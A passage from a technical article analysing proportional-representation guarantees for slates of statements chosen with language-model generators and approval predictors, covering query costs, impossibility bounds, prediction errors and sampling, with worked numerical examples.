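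Small groups lose much of their protection long before that. In this town 25 people control 25 words, but the guarantee covers only statements of up to 16 words, because 25 × 0.64 = 16. Five people are protected only for statements of up to three words, which is too short for most opinions about town planning. For the guarantee to be useful to a minority of that size, an organiser needs a larger budget, a better generator, or both.

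Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can improve on 2β + δ, and that 1/(γμ) can be improved only slightly for slates with many statements. Better queries are therefore the main way to get a stronger guarantee.

### Guarantee against number of queries

The complex version needs many more generative queries to achieve its guarantee. Fish and colleagues' Process 1 makes one query for each statement on the slate. Algorithm 1 has to search at every required level and for every length limit, and most of these attempts add nothing. With r levels, the fast version makes at most r queries per length limit over a whole run. The complex version makes one query at the top level, two at the next, and so on, up to r(r + 1)/2 per length limit. With seven levels, the maximum per length limit is 7 queries for the fast version and 28 for the complex version.

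The two versions also differ in the number of length limits when voters control more than one word each. Boehmer and colleagues' bound still holds with the fast version's short list of lengths when μ is below 1. However, they argue that the short list no longer suffices in this case, because the generator may miss statements of exactly those lengths, and they state Theorem 3.2 for the full list.

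This is because the proof still works when we replace its limit x with the next limit on the short list. The generator then searches at least as far as before, so it still covers α. The answer may be a few words longer, but the short list contains the longest statement that each number of voters is entitled to, so the answer needs no more approvers than a statement of x words. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The fast version therefore lacks only the margin in the levels, which an organiser can add without using the full list of lengths.

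The table gives upper limits on the number of generative queries when there are seven levels. Each statement added to the slate adds one query in the fast version and up to seven in the others. The second case is the same size as the Bowling Green test.

| Version | 100 voters, 100 words | 41 voters, 164 words | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 700 | 287 | None once β or δ is 1 or more |
| Short list of lengths, all levels from m up | 2,800 | 1,148 | (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR |
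| Complex | 2,800 | 4,592 | (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR |

The procedure also makes approval queries, because each new candidate needs a prediction for every voter still in S. For 2,800 candidates and 100 voters, that could mean 280,000 predictions.

Much of this work is repetition. If nobody has left since the procedure last sent the query for level 7 with a given limit, the same query at m = 6 has the same inputs, so the procedure can reuse the old answer. It needs new queries for the higher levels only after someone has left. It also needs to make the prediction for a given voter and statement only once.

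Keeping old candidates is safe because, as Boehmer and colleagues point out, their results remain valid if the procedure considers additional statements within the length limit. In the town where everyone thinks alike, keeping them would have been enough to fix the fast version, which would then have accepted the statement that everyone rates at 7 at m = 6.

In general, however, old candidates can't replace new queries, because their supporters may have left in the meantime. Boehmer and colleagues saw this repeatedly in runs of PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), their implementation of Algorithm 1 with GPT-4o. A long consensus statement narrowly missed the required number of approvers at a high level. Some of its supporters then left after approving a shorter one. By the time m had dropped far enough for the long statement to pass with its original supporters, too few of them remained.

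PROSE uses a hand-picked list of lengths rather than following either version exactly. Boehmer and colleagues chose this to save money, and because the fast version had done nearly as well as the complex one in simulations. For the 80 drug reviews with a budget of 160 words, PROSE tries 17 limits between 2 and 80 words. It steps through nine required levels from 5.5 down to 0, since its predicted utilities can be as low as 0.

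The gaps between the length limits on PROSE's list weaken the guarantee. Under exact cBJR, 21 reviewers have a claim to a 41-word statement. The shortest limit on the list that allows such a statement is 50 words, and an answer of that length needs 25 approvers. Even with perfect queries, the proof therefore guarantees representation here only to groups of 25 or more. It also doesn't cover statements longer than 80 words, although a large majority would have a claim to one under exact cBJR.

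Whether the additional levels help in practice depends on the generator. PROSE first picks a group of like-minded voters and then prompts GPT-4o to write a statement for them. Three of its four methods for picking the group set the group's size from the length limit, not the requested level, and the prompt doesn't include the level either. Querying such a generator at level 7 instead of level 6 amounts to giving it another attempt. Fish and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a single call to the model, which produced statements that varied too little with the requested rank. More attempts can still improve γ, but the margin that protects the complex version requires a generator that returns better-liked statements when queried at a higher level.

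In the four tests, PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per slate and read 9.6 to 25.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A variant that chose five statements without regard to length took 7 to 12 minutes and read 2.1 to 4.4 million. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites the many model calls each generative query requires as a reason against using this approach in systems that would need a new slate while answering a user. A town that consults its residents once a year can wait an hour, so it has little reason to choose the faster variant, whose guarantee is lost as soon as one error reaches a full level.

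## How much of the loss no procedure can avoid

Algorithm 1 guarantees (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR, which is close to the best that any procedure can guarantee with the same queries. Boehmer and colleagues prove this with examples of populations and permitted query answers on which no procedure can do much better. Fish and colleagues do the same for generators that can take in only some of the voters at a time. How much these limits matter in practice depends on how unusual such populations and answers are.

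### Rating errors: a shortfall of 2β + δ

Boehmer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that no procedure can guarantee a shortfall below 2β + δ, even if all statements have the same length and the generator never misses a supporter.

To see why, take 16 voters and a slate of eight statements, so that any two voters who agree can claim a place. Let β = δ = 1. Fourteen voters form a majority camp, and the other two, the hidden pair, hold a different view. Each camp has a best statement, which its members rate at 4, and many other wordings of the same view, which they rate at 3. Everyone rates the other camp's statements at 1. The published proof uses a more elaborate population, but two camps are enough.

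The queries answer as follows:

- The generative query looks at which camp has more members in the set it receives and returns a new wording of that camp's view. If the camps tie, it returns the majority's view. This satisfies δ = 1, because the wording has as many supporters as the best statement, one level lower.
- The approval query returns 2 for every voter and every wording. The true ratings are 1 and 3, so it is never off by more than one level.

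However many queries the procedure makes, the statements it receives differ but their predictions are identical. It must choose eight of these statements, each written for some set of voters. A statement expresses the hidden pair's view only if members of the pair made up more than half of the set it was written for. That set must therefore be one member of the pair alone, both members, or both members and one other voter.

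Sixteen voters form 120 possible pairs, and any eight sets leave at least 28 of these pairs without a statement of their own. So for any slate, the hidden pair may be one of those left out. Its members then rate everything on the slate at 1, although they would rate their best statement at 4. This shortfall of three levels equals 2β + δ.

The generator accounts for one of the three lost levels, since even a wording of the pair's own view would have earned only a 3. The other two are lost because, with β = 1, the predictor can return 2 for ratings of both 1 and 3, though ratings of 1 and 4 always lead to different predictions. If predictions are at most β₁ too low and β₂ too high, ratings β₁ + β₂ apart can receive the same prediction, so the tighter shortfall of β₁ + β₂ + δ for uneven errors is also the best possible.

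Generating more statements doesn't avoid the loss. A procedure that queries the generator about each voter separately obtains a wording that suits the pair, but can't distinguish that wording from the others. Protecting only larger groups doesn't avoid the loss either, because the same counting argument applies to a hidden group two or three times the minimum size, as long as the slate is long enough.

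The population in this example is ordinary, but the predictor is unusual because it ignores both the voter and the statement. An organiser would notice a predictor that gives everyone the same rating. The one that Fish and colleagues tested correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs with different true ratings, compared with 50% for a constant predictor. The proof also does not use the content of the statements, but anyone who read the slate would see that all eight made the same point. Finally, the theorem limits only what a procedure can guarantee. A procedure that picked eight of the 16 voters at random and requested a statement for each would include the hidden pair's view in 77% of runs.

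In a milder and more realistic form of the problem, a predictor is informative about most people but returns middling ratings for the members of one small religious community, whatever the statement. For that community, the procedure is in the same position as in the proof. More approval queries to the same model won't help, so the organiser needs information from elsewhere, such as actual ratings from some of the community's members.

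### Support and length errors: almost 1/(γμ)

Theorem 3.4 concerns generators that find too few supporters or use too many words. Let |W| be the number of statements on the slate. Even with exact approval queries, no procedure can guarantee (b, d)-cBJR with

d = (1/μ) × |W| / (|W|γ + 1),

whatever shortfall b it tolerates, provided the scale has more than b + 1 levels. As the slate gets longer, this value approaches Algorithm 1's factor of 1/(γμ). The table shows it for μ = 1.

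| γ | Limit with 5 statements | Limit with 20 statements | Algorithm 1's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

A value below 1 does not rule out any procedure, because even the exact axiom has d = 1. With five statements and γ = 0.9, the theorem therefore does not settle whether some procedure could fully compensate for the generator's error.

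Boehmer and colleagues prove the theorem with a population in which every group up to a certain size has a statement that only its members approve. For γ = 0.5, a much simpler population gives the same values. Suppose 35 voters form seven blocs of five, and each bloc has a statement that all its members approve and nobody else does. Two of the blocs would also approve a joint statement, but the generator never returns it. For any set of voters, the generator returns the statement of the bloc with the most members in the set. This satisfies γ = 0.5, because whichever of the two blocs has more members in the set makes up at least half of the joint statement's supporters there.

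With five places, it takes seven voters to claim a statement. The procedure can choose from seven statements, one for each bloc, so it has to leave two out. Whichever five it picks, the two blocs without a statement may be the ones that would have agreed on the joint statement. Together they have ten members, 10/7 ≈ 1.43 times the number needed for a claim, and they approve nothing on the slate. With 22 blocs and 20 places, the same argument gives a ratio of 1.82.

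This failure is less contrived than the constant predictor. It is easy to imagine a generator that writes good statements for separate blocs but misses a compromise between two of them. Boehmer and colleagues report that their own generator starts to do worse when it must serve too many people with diverse opinions. The failure also depends on which blocs are left out. If only one pair of blocs has a joint statement and the procedure chooses five statements at random, it leaves out exactly that pair in one run out of 21. If every pair of blocs could agree on something, every run leaves out a pair that has a joint statement.

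The factor 1/μ comes from the generator's wordiness. With μ = 0.8, the generator may take about 20 words (exactly 19, because the definition rounds up) to express what could be said in 16. A much lower length limit doesn't help, because it puts the 16-word statement outside the range the generator actually searches. The group then has to use the longer version.

In the town of 100 voters with a 100-word budget and γ = μ = 0.8, exact cBJR entitles 20 voters to a 20-word statement they agree on. Suppose every group of up to 23 voters has a 20-word statement that only its members approve. The generator may return longer statements, of about 25 words, with only 19 supporters each. Four of these use nearly the whole budget, and at most 76 voters approve any of them. At least 24 voters then approve nothing in the output, although any 23 of them agree on a 20-word statement. So no procedure can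 protect every group of 23 here, while Algorithm 1 protects every group of 31 or more. Neither result covers groups of 24 to 30.

### Closing the gap when statements have equal length

In the town with seven blocs, Algorithm 1 can cause far more loss than the theorem proves unavoidable. It requires seven approvers for each statement, but each bloc's statement has only five, so the algorithm rejects them all at every level above the lowest, m = 1. At that level, everyone counts as approving every statement, so all candidates tie. If the algorithm breaks these ties badly, it fills the slate with statements nobody likes. This leaves all 35 voters unserved but does not violate the guarantee, which covers only groups of 14 or more that agree on a statement. An organiser can easily reduce this risk by breaking ties in favour of candidates with more approvers at higher levels.

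Proposition 3.5 of Boehmer and colleagues removes the gap by requiring fewer approvers. For k statements of equal length, the refined procedure accepts a candidate with nγ/(kγ + 1) approvers instead of n/k. In the example, this threshold is 35 × 0.5/3.5 = 5.

Suppose the procedure requires q approvers and removes q voters for each statement. A group can then miss out in two ways. If it has fewer than q/γ members, the generator may return a statement with too few approvers. And after k statements, n − kq voters are still waiting, so the slate may fill up before any member of the group gets a statement. Lowering q makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely:

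| Approvers required (q) | Group size at which the generator must find enough approvers | Voters left when the slate is full | Smallest group size the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

The best choice is q = 5, where the two limits meet. No procedure can protect every group of ten in this town, so 11 is the best possible result. (As printed, the proposition claims a factor slightly below k/(kγ + 1), which would contradict the example with seven blocs. The proof works for a factor slightly above it.)

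On a short slate, the refined procedure can fully offset the shortcomings of a fairly good generator. With 100 voters, four statements and γ = 0.8, it requires 20 approvers per statement instead of 25. The generator can then find a statement with enough approvers for any group of 25, and only 20 voters are left at the end. Every group large enough to claim a statement under exact BJR is therefore protected, as long as predictions are exact and δ = 0. With larger rating errors, the shortfall of 2β + δ remains.

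The organiser has to know γ to set q, and guessing too low is riskier than guessing too high. In the 35-voter example, an organiser who guesses 0.8 requires six approvers and still protects groups of 12, while one who guesses 0.25 requires four and protects only groups of 16, which is worse than Algorithm 1. The proposition also assumes that μ is known, but μ has no effect when every statement has length 1, because the definition rounds the searched length up to 1.

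A lower requirement also lets large groups take more than their share. Suppose 25 of the 35 voters think alike and rate several similar statements at the top level, while the other ten agree on a statement they rate one level lower. With q = 5, the 25 fill all five places before the procedure reaches the lower level, and the ten get nothing. This happens even if the generator makes no mistakes. With q = 7 and a generator that performs well in that run, the 25 get three statements at the top level, and the ten can still get theirs. The refined procedure improves the worst case by giving up protection that a good generator would have provided, so it makes sense only if the organiser has evidence that γ is low.

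Boehmer and colleagues close the gap only for statements of equal length. The formula for q uses the number of statements, which a word budget doesn't fix in advance.

### Generators that see only some of the voters

So far, the generator has been able to consider every remaining voter at once. To do this, its prompt has to contain enough about each person to predict their opinion of any statement, which Fish and colleagues estimate takes hundreds of tokens or more per person. They used GPT-4o, which has a 128,000-token limit, so at 200 tokens per person a prompt can describe at most 640 people.

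When a query can cover only a limited number of voters, a niche statement that only the voters in the prompt like can displace one that is popular with everybody. Fish and colleagues call this overshadowing. Their Proposition 3 rules out even plain JR when queries cover too few voters, with the threshold at (n/k)(1 − 1/k). For a consultation with 8,000 participants (n) and five statements (k), the threshold is 1,280 people.

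A generator that returns a niche statement makes no error on the question it received, because everyone in the prompt approves of the statement. But when the whole population agrees on one popular statement, the niche statement has only 1,280 of 8,000 possible supporters, so the generator's γ is 0.16.

Approval queries can detect this problem but can't solve it. They show that a niche statement has only 1,280 of the 1,600 approvers it needs, so Algorithm 1 rejects it at every level above the lowest. But the next query for a statement may return another niche one.

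The obstacle disappears in principle once a query can cover n/k voters, rounded up. If the prompt contains exactly the members of a like-minded group of that size, an exact generator must return something at least as good for them as the statement they agree on. The procedure isn't given the group's membership, but it can try every set of n/k voters and use approval queries to compare the answers. Fish and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that this achieves BJR. With 100 voters and five statements, the first round alone would take about 5 × 10²⁰ generative queries.

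Theorem 5 shows that if each query covers at most an eighth of all voters, any procedure that guarantees JR needs exponentially many generative queries, at least (2/k) × e^(n/(12k)).

In the proof, with 960 voters and ten places, each voter is randomly assigned one of five colours. Each colour has a popular statement that all its voters approve, giving it about 192 supporters. Every set of 48 voters also has niche statements that only they approve. A query covers at most 120 voters, of whom about 24 have any given colour. A niche statement can have 48 supporters among those 120, so it beats the popular ones unless the query includes twice the expected number of voters of some colour.

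If the procedure finds only niche statements, its ten choices serve at most 480 people. At least 480 others are spread over five colours, so at least n/k = 96 of them share a colour.

The formula gives about 600 queries for this case, and about 1.8 million for twice as many voters. It is not very informative for small surveys. With 96 voters and four statements, for example, it gives fewer than four queries, which is no more than Process 1 makes.

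PROSE gets round Theorem 5 by choosing a suitable group before writing the statement, although this comes without a guarantee. It compares voters using numerical representations of what each person wrote, which neither type of query provides. If the groups are good, the procedure doesn't need to search all possible sets. Proposition 3 still applies, because a group that is much too small can still have its own niche statement.

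### When a random sample is enough

Fish and colleagues think it highly implausible that real populations have as many unrelated niche statements as these proofs need. They use the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory, to measure how close a population could come to having that many.

Within a set of possible voters, a statement and a level pick out the voters who rate the statement at that level or higher. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set in which every subset can be picked out this way. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the dimension is infinite.

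Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right and voters prefer statements closer to their own position. For two voters with different positions, we can find a statement and a level that pick out either one, both or neither. For three voters, no statement can reach a level for the two outer ones without also reaching it for the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. With three dimensions of opinion, such as social, economic and religious views, it is 4.

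By Theorem 6, if the VC dimension d is finite, a procedure can achieve BJR with high probability using generative queries that each cover O(k⁴(d + log(k/δ))) voters, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. These symbols are different from the d in (b, d)-cBJR and the δ used for the generator's error.

The procedure, Process 2, draws a new random sample in each round and asks for a statement that suits the sampled voters who are still waiting. For five statements, the proof requires that for every statement and every level, the share of supporters in the sample is within one percentage point of their share in the population. The rest follows in three steps:

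1. A group of 20% of the population that agrees on a statement makes up at least 19% of the sample. Process 2 asks for the statement that 19% of the sample rate as highly as possible, so the answer reaches at least the group's level.
2. That answer has at least 18% of the population behind it at this level. The procedure matches 18% of all voters to it, and all of them rate it at least that highly.
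3. After five rounds, only 10% of the voters are left. That is too few for a claim, so every group of 20% has had at least one member matched to a good enough statement.

Overshadowing is what machine learning researchers call overfitting. It happens when a statement looks popular in the sample only because the generator tailored it to those people. A finite VC dimension limits how much tailoring is possible, so in a large enough sample no statement can look much more popular than it is.

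The proof requires a very large sample of 16 × C × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)) voters, where C is a constant without a stated value. The k⁴ appears because the sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is 1/(4k²), or one point with five statements. With five statements (k = 5), three dimensions of opinion (d = 3) and a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01), the sample is about 100,000 × C voters, and the steps of the proof require C to be at least in the tens. If the population is at most twice the size of the required sample, the procedure uses everyone.

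Fish and colleagues also bound the VC dimension without assuming anything about opinions, only that statements have limited length. For 50-word statements the bound is about 1,000, which raises the sample to 10 million × C. Their theorem shows that the sample can stay the same size as the population grows, and they conclude that the process can scale to a national audience with a language model that reads a limited amount of text. However, the samples for which they prove the theorem would not fit into GPT-4o's prompt.

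An organiser can use a smaller sample by accepting a weaker guarantee. If the margin is five percentage points instead of one, the sample is 25 times smaller. The procedure then looks for a statement that suits 25% of the sample, which means it suits at least 20% of the population. It matches 20% of the voters to that statement. By the same proof, the guarantee covers every group of at least 30% of the population, 1.5 times the usual minimum. For a fixed factor like 1.5, the sample grows with k² instead of k⁴.

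For comparison, a pollster measuring support of about 20% for a single statement needs roughly 6,100 people for a margin of one point and 250 for a margin of five, at 95% confidence. The theorem requires a larger sample because the margin must hold for every possible statement at once. But 250 people would fit into a prompt, and the procedure can then check whether the sample was good enough by using approval queries to predict how everyone would rate a candidate statement, including the people who weren't in the prompt. If predicted support is much lower among those people, the statement was probably tailored to the sample, and the organiser can draw a new sample.

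## When approval is yes or no and some voters are mispredicted

With yes-or-no approvals, a single wrong prediction makes β equal to 1, so the guarantee of Boehmer and colleagues doesn't rule out any slate. To get a useful bound, we have to count the mispredicted voters.

### A bound that counts voters

For any one statement, let f₋ be the largest number of true approvers that the predictor misses, and f₊ the largest number of voters it wrongly counts as approvers. We derived the bound below from Boehmer and colleagues' definitions. It applies to Algorithm 1 with k places of equal length and a generator whose only fault is reaching just a share γ of the best possible support.

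Any group that shares an approved statement and has at least

(n/k + f₋)/γ + k·f₊

members contains someone who truly approves their assigned statement.

To prove this, suppose G is a group of this size and none of its members truly approves their assigned statement. Algorithm 1 starts at the level "yes", where it adds a statement only if at least n/k of the waiting voters are predicted to approve it, and then removes n/k of those voters. Any member of G removed at this level was wrongly predicted to approve their assigned statement. This can happen to at most f₊ members for each statement, so at most k·f₊ members are removed at this level.

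At least (n/k + f₋)/γ members of G are therefore still waiting when the level ends. They all approve the same statement, so the generator must return one with at least n/k + f₋ true approvers among the waiting voters. The predictor misses at most f₋ of them, so it counts at least n/k, which is enough to add the statement. This means the level can't have ended for lack of approvers. It also can't have ended because the slate was full, since k statements would have removed all n voters, including the rest of G.

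With 1,000 voters, five places, γ = 0.8 and f₋ = f₊ = 20, the bound is (200 + 20)/0.8 + 5 × 20 = 375, compared with 200 when the answers are exact. At most 374 people can approve any given statement without approving the one assigned to them. The generator's error raises the group size from 200 to 250, the missed approvals raise it to 275, and the false approvals raise it to 375.

We can tighten the bound slightly, to 355. If the level ends for lack of approvers, the procedure has added at most k − 1 statements, so we need to consider only four rounds of false approvals.

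An organiser who knows γ and f₋ can also lower the number of approvers required, as in the refined procedure for statements of equal length. In this example, requiring 156 approvers instead of 200 lowers the bound from 375 to 321. As before, the drawback is that a large group can then take more than its share of the places.

### Why false approvals cost more than missed ones

If the predictor misses a voter's approval, that voter stays in the pool and can still get a statement later, but a voter it wrongly counts as approving may be assigned a statement they don't approve and permanently removed from the pool. Missed approvals therefore matter only in the round when a group's statement fails to pass, while false approvals can shrink the group in every earlier round.

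Suppose 1,000 voters are split into a camp of 750 and a camp of 250, and each camp approves only its own statements. The generator is exact and the predictor detects every real approval, but for every statement of the large camp it also wrongly counts 20 members of the small camp as approving. In the worst case, all 20 are among the 200 voters the procedure removes.

| Round | Large camp still waiting | Small camp still waiting |
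|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 250 |
| 2 | 570 | 230 |
| 3 | 390 | 210 |
| 4 | 210 | 190 |
| 5 | 30 | 170 |

The large camp's statements have the most support in each of the first four rounds, so it gets four places. By the fifth round, the small camp has only 170 members left, fewer than the 200 needed for a place. The small camp makes up a quarter of the population and had enough members for a place at the start, but lost it because of 80 wrong predictions.

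On a rating scale, the procedure removes the voters with the highest predictions first. With yes-or-no predictions, all 770 predicted approvers in the first round are tied. If the procedure removes 200 of them at random, it removes only about five of the 20 wrongly counted voters. If later rounds also choose at random, the small camp has about 227 members at the start of the fourth round, more than the large camp, and gets its statement. If the predictor also gives a confidence level for each prediction, removing the most confident cases first may work better still.

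Errors weaken the guarantee more when the slate is longer. With 20 places instead of five, the same predictor and generator give a bound of 87.5 + 400, which rounds up to 488 people, while exact answers would protect a group of 50.

### What random errors do to the count

So far, f₋ and f₊ have been worst-case counts. Now suppose that each prediction is independently wrong with a probability of 10%. If a statement has 130 true approvers among 1,000 voters, the predictions will on average count 117 of them and 87 of the other 870 voters as approvers. That makes 204 predicted approvers, so the statement will usually pass a threshold of 200. If the procedure then assigns the statement to 200 of the 204 at random and removes them, about 85 of those removed will have a statement they don't approve.

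Choosing the best of several candidates makes this worse. A statement with 110 true approvers has an expected count of 188 and reaches 200 about 11% of the time. But if the generator returns 20 such statements and their errors are independent, at least one reaches 200 about 91% of the time.

In general, let p₋ be the probability that the predictor misses a true approver and p₊ the probability that it wrongly counts someone else. If t of the s waiting voters approve a statement, its expected count is (1 − p₋)t + p₊(s − t). With both error rates at 10%, the same threshold of 200 means different things in different rounds:

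| Voters still waiting | True approvers needed for an expected count of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 |
| 800 | 150 |
| 600 | 175 |
| 400 | 200 |
| 200 | 225 |

Random errors thus make it too easy to get a place early on and too hard at the end. When only 200 voters remain, even a statement that all of them approve has an expected count of only 180 predicted approvers. Whichever group comes last will almost certainly fail at the level "yes". Its representation then depends on how the procedure breaks ties at the lowest level, which is another reason to break them in favor of candidates with more predicted approvers.

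### Correcting the count

If we know the error rates, we can solve the formula for t:

estimated true approvers = (count − p₊s)/(1 − p₋ − p₊).

In the first round s equals n, so a count of 204 gives an estimate of (204 − 100)/0.8 = 130 true approvers, which matches the actual number in the example. To accept only statements with an estimated 200 true approvers, the procedure should require a count of 260 in the first round. In the last round, where the statement takes all the remaining voters, the procedure should require a count of 180.

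The corrected number is still uncertain. With 1,000 voters and 10% error rates, chance alone gives it a 95% margin of error of about 23 either way. At error rates of 40%, the denominator falls to 0.2 and the margin grows to about 150, which makes the estimate nearly useless for a threshold of 200. The estimate also depends on knowing the error rates well. If the organiser believes p₊ is 8% when it is 10%, the same count of 204 gives an estimate of 151 instead of 130.

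A larger problem is that the correction estimates how many people approve a statement but doesn't identify them. A statement with exactly 200 true approvers has an expected count of 260 predicted approvers, made up of 180 true approvers and 80 others. If the procedure removes 200 of these at random, about 62 of those removed don't approve the statement. A like-minded group of 200 that doesn't approve this statement would lose about 15 members in that round alone. The correction keeps weak statements off the slate, but false approvals still shrink groups that are not yet represented.

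The correction can also be unfair when the predictor is more accurate for some people than for others. Suppose the error rate is 5% for a majority of 800 voters and 30% for a minority of 200, which averages to 10%. If the whole minority and nobody else approves a statement, the expected number of predicted approvals is 140 from the minority and 40 from the majority. Using the average error rate, the correction turns this total of 180 into an estimate of 100, half the true number, and the procedure rejects the statement.

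If 200 members of the majority approve a statement, the estimated number of approvers is 225. At these rates, a majority statement needs only 178 true approvers to pass, while a minority statement would need 400, which is twice the minority's size.

The organiser can avoid this by correcting each group's count separately. This gives (140 − 60)/0.4 = 200 for the minority and (40 − 40)/0.9 = 0 for the majority, so the total is right again. The organiser must know who belongs to which group and have enough real votes from each to estimate its error rates. The estimate is also noisier, with a margin of about 34 instead of 23.

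Repeating the questions can help if the errors are independent, but a language model's errors may not be. In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, independently of the others, even when the same person answers the same question again. They try to maximize coverage, the share of voters who approve at least one statement on the slate. They prove that repeating every question a number of times that grows only logarithmically is enough to reach, with high probability, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage, and that no method can do this with far fewer answers.

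For a Polis consultation on Uber in Taiwan, with 1,921 participants and 197 comments, their bound calls for asking each question 32 times when 10% of answers are wrong, which comes to about 12 million answers. In their tests on 18 Polis datasets and 100 synthetic ones, coverage without repetition was still between 95% and 97% of its error-free value on average when 10% of answers were wrong.

However, coverage is an easier goal to meet than representation. A slate of five statements could cover 75% of the voters and still leave out a like-minded 25%, which is more than the 20% needed to earn a place on the slate.

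### Treating doubtful predictions as unknown

Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) prove in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* that a finished slate keeps justified representation (JR) if a voter turns out not to approve a statement that isn't on it, or turns out to approve one that is. The slate can lose JR only if the predictions wrongly count approvals for statements on it or miss approvals for statements off it.

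This suggests a simple check, which we also derived ourselves. For each statement off the slate, let c be the number of predicted approvers who are not predicted to approve anything on the slate. At most c + f₋ + k·f₊ people actually approve this statement and nothing on the slate. If this bound is below n/k for every statement off the slate, the slate satisfies JR with respect to those statements. With 1,000 voters, five places and f₋ = f₊ = 20, the check requires c to be below 80 for each statement.

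The check works for any slate, however it was produced, and doesn't involve γ. But it covers only the alternatives the organiser checks, and it establishes plain JR, not the balanced version.

Imber and colleagues don't need error counts, because they assume we know which votes are uncertain. Each voter approves some statements, disapproves others, and has an unknown opinion of the rest. A slate satisfies JR whatever the unknown votes are if it does so in the worst case, where all the unknown votes are disapprovals for statements on the slate and approvals for statements off it. This case takes little computation to test.

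An organiser could mark every doubtful prediction as unknown and run this test. Suppose there are 1,000 voters and a slate of five, and 170 voters certainly approve some alternative and certainly approve nothing on the slate. For another 40 voters, both their approval of the alternative and their only possible approval on the slate are unknown. The test treats these 40 as approving the alternative and nothing on the slate. That makes a group of 210, above the JR threshold of 200, so the slate fails. The slate may still satisfy JR if the 40 do approve something on it, so the organiser knows which 40 people to ask.

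Aziz, Kagita and colleagues (2024), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty*, replace "unknown" with probabilities, which may come from a machine-learning predictor's confidence. In one of their models, each voter approves each candidate independently with a given probability. Computing the exact probability that a given slate satisfies JR is then intractable in general, and so is finding the slate with the highest probability. An organiser can still estimate the probability for a finished slate to within about three percentage points by drawing every approval 1,000 times according to these probabilities and testing the slate each time.

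Assuming independence can make this answer badly wrong. Suppose the predictor gives each of 250 people in a religious community a 70% chance of approving a compromise, and nothing on the slate suits them. If their approvals are independent, about 175 of them approve it, and the chance that 200 or more do, enough for a valid claim, is below 0.1%. If instead the predictor is unsure how the whole community reads one phrase in the compromise, so that either all 250 approve or none do, the chance of a valid claim is 70%.

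Another of Aziz and colleagues' models can represent this, because it lists complete sets of votes and gives each a probability. The exact calculation is also easy in this model, since it only requires testing the slate against each listed set. However, it is hard to decide which sets of votes to list.

### Asking real voters about a few statements

Halpern and colleagues avoid prediction errors by using only real votes. Their procedure draws participants at random, asks each about a limited number of comments, and uses the answers to choose what to ask the next participants. They call the answers noisy, but the votes are correct and the noise comes only from sampling.

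This provably achieves extended justified representation with high probability, a guarantee that also lets large groups claim several places. An approximate version requires groups to be 1/α times as large, much as an imperfect generator raises the required size by a factor of 1/γ.

The number of participants the proof requires is far too large for most consultations. With 200 comments, five places, 20 questions per person and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives more than four billion participants for α = 1 and about 13 million for α = 0.5. Their experiments on Polis data used between 87 and 1,000 participants, and a statistical model filled in missing votes so that there were answers to sample from. A more efficient version of the procedure met a sufficient condition for α = 1 in 83% of cases and for α = 0.75 in all of them.

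The guarantee requires choosing questions as the votes come in. Suppose half the voters approve only comment 1, while the other half approve comments 2 and 3. A slate of two must include comment 1, but each comment has 50% support, so separate polls can't tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires asking the same voters about two of the comments. With many comments and a longer slate, the number of participants needed for a questionnaire fixed in advance may grow with the eleventh power of the number of comments.

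Halpern and colleagues also consider predicting the missing votes and then applying an ordinary committee rule. They think this is unlikely to give worst-case guarantees like theirs. The bound with f₋ and f₊ doesn't contradict them, because it depends on those two counts, which are difficult to establish for statements that don't exist yet.

### Stable slates and representative slates

Other researchers study whether errors change the outcome. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) prove in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* that adding or removing a single approval can replace the entire committee under several rules designed for diversity or proportionality. If the rule elects the candidates with the most approvals, one such change replaces at most one member.

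A single wrong prediction can change the whole slate without destroying representation. With 1,000 voters, five places, an exact generator and f₋ = f₊ = 1, the bound rises only from 200 to 206, so the new slate must still serve every group of 206. If an organiser reruns the procedure and gets five new statements, that doesn't show that either slate is unfair, though participants may reasonably want an explanation.

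Robustness to noise also doesn't make a rule suitable for this task. *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) assumes that there is one correct committee and every vote is a noisy estimate of it, then examines which rules find this committee given enough votes. Electing the most approved candidates succeeds under a broader range of noise than maximizing coverage does.

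That is useful when voters are trying to identify the best candidates and differ only because they make mistakes. In a consultation, people also differ because they want different things. A rule that treats a minority's votes as errors can produce a very stable slate that leaves the minority out.

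## Separating welfare lost in generation from welfare lost in selection

A slate can represent every large group and still suit people poorly on average. The organiser then needs to know whether the generator failed to produce better statements or the procedure failed to select them. Generating more candidates may help in the first case, and better predictions may help in the second.

### Splitting the loss in two

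We start with a procedure that returns a single statement. A statement's welfare is the average of all voters' true utilities for it. The generated pool holds everything the generator wrote during the run, including statements that the procedure rejected. In terms of welfare,

best possible − chosen = (best possible − best generated) + (best generated − chosen).

The first bracket is the generation loss and the second is the selection loss, and neither can be negative. This split is our own, though we only add and subtract the same number to get it.

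Suppose the best possible statement has a welfare of 6.0, the best one in the pool has 5.2, and the procedure selects one with 4.9. The generation loss is 0.8 and the selection loss is 0.3. A perfect predictor would eliminate only the selection loss, because the statement with a welfare of 6.0 is not in the pool.

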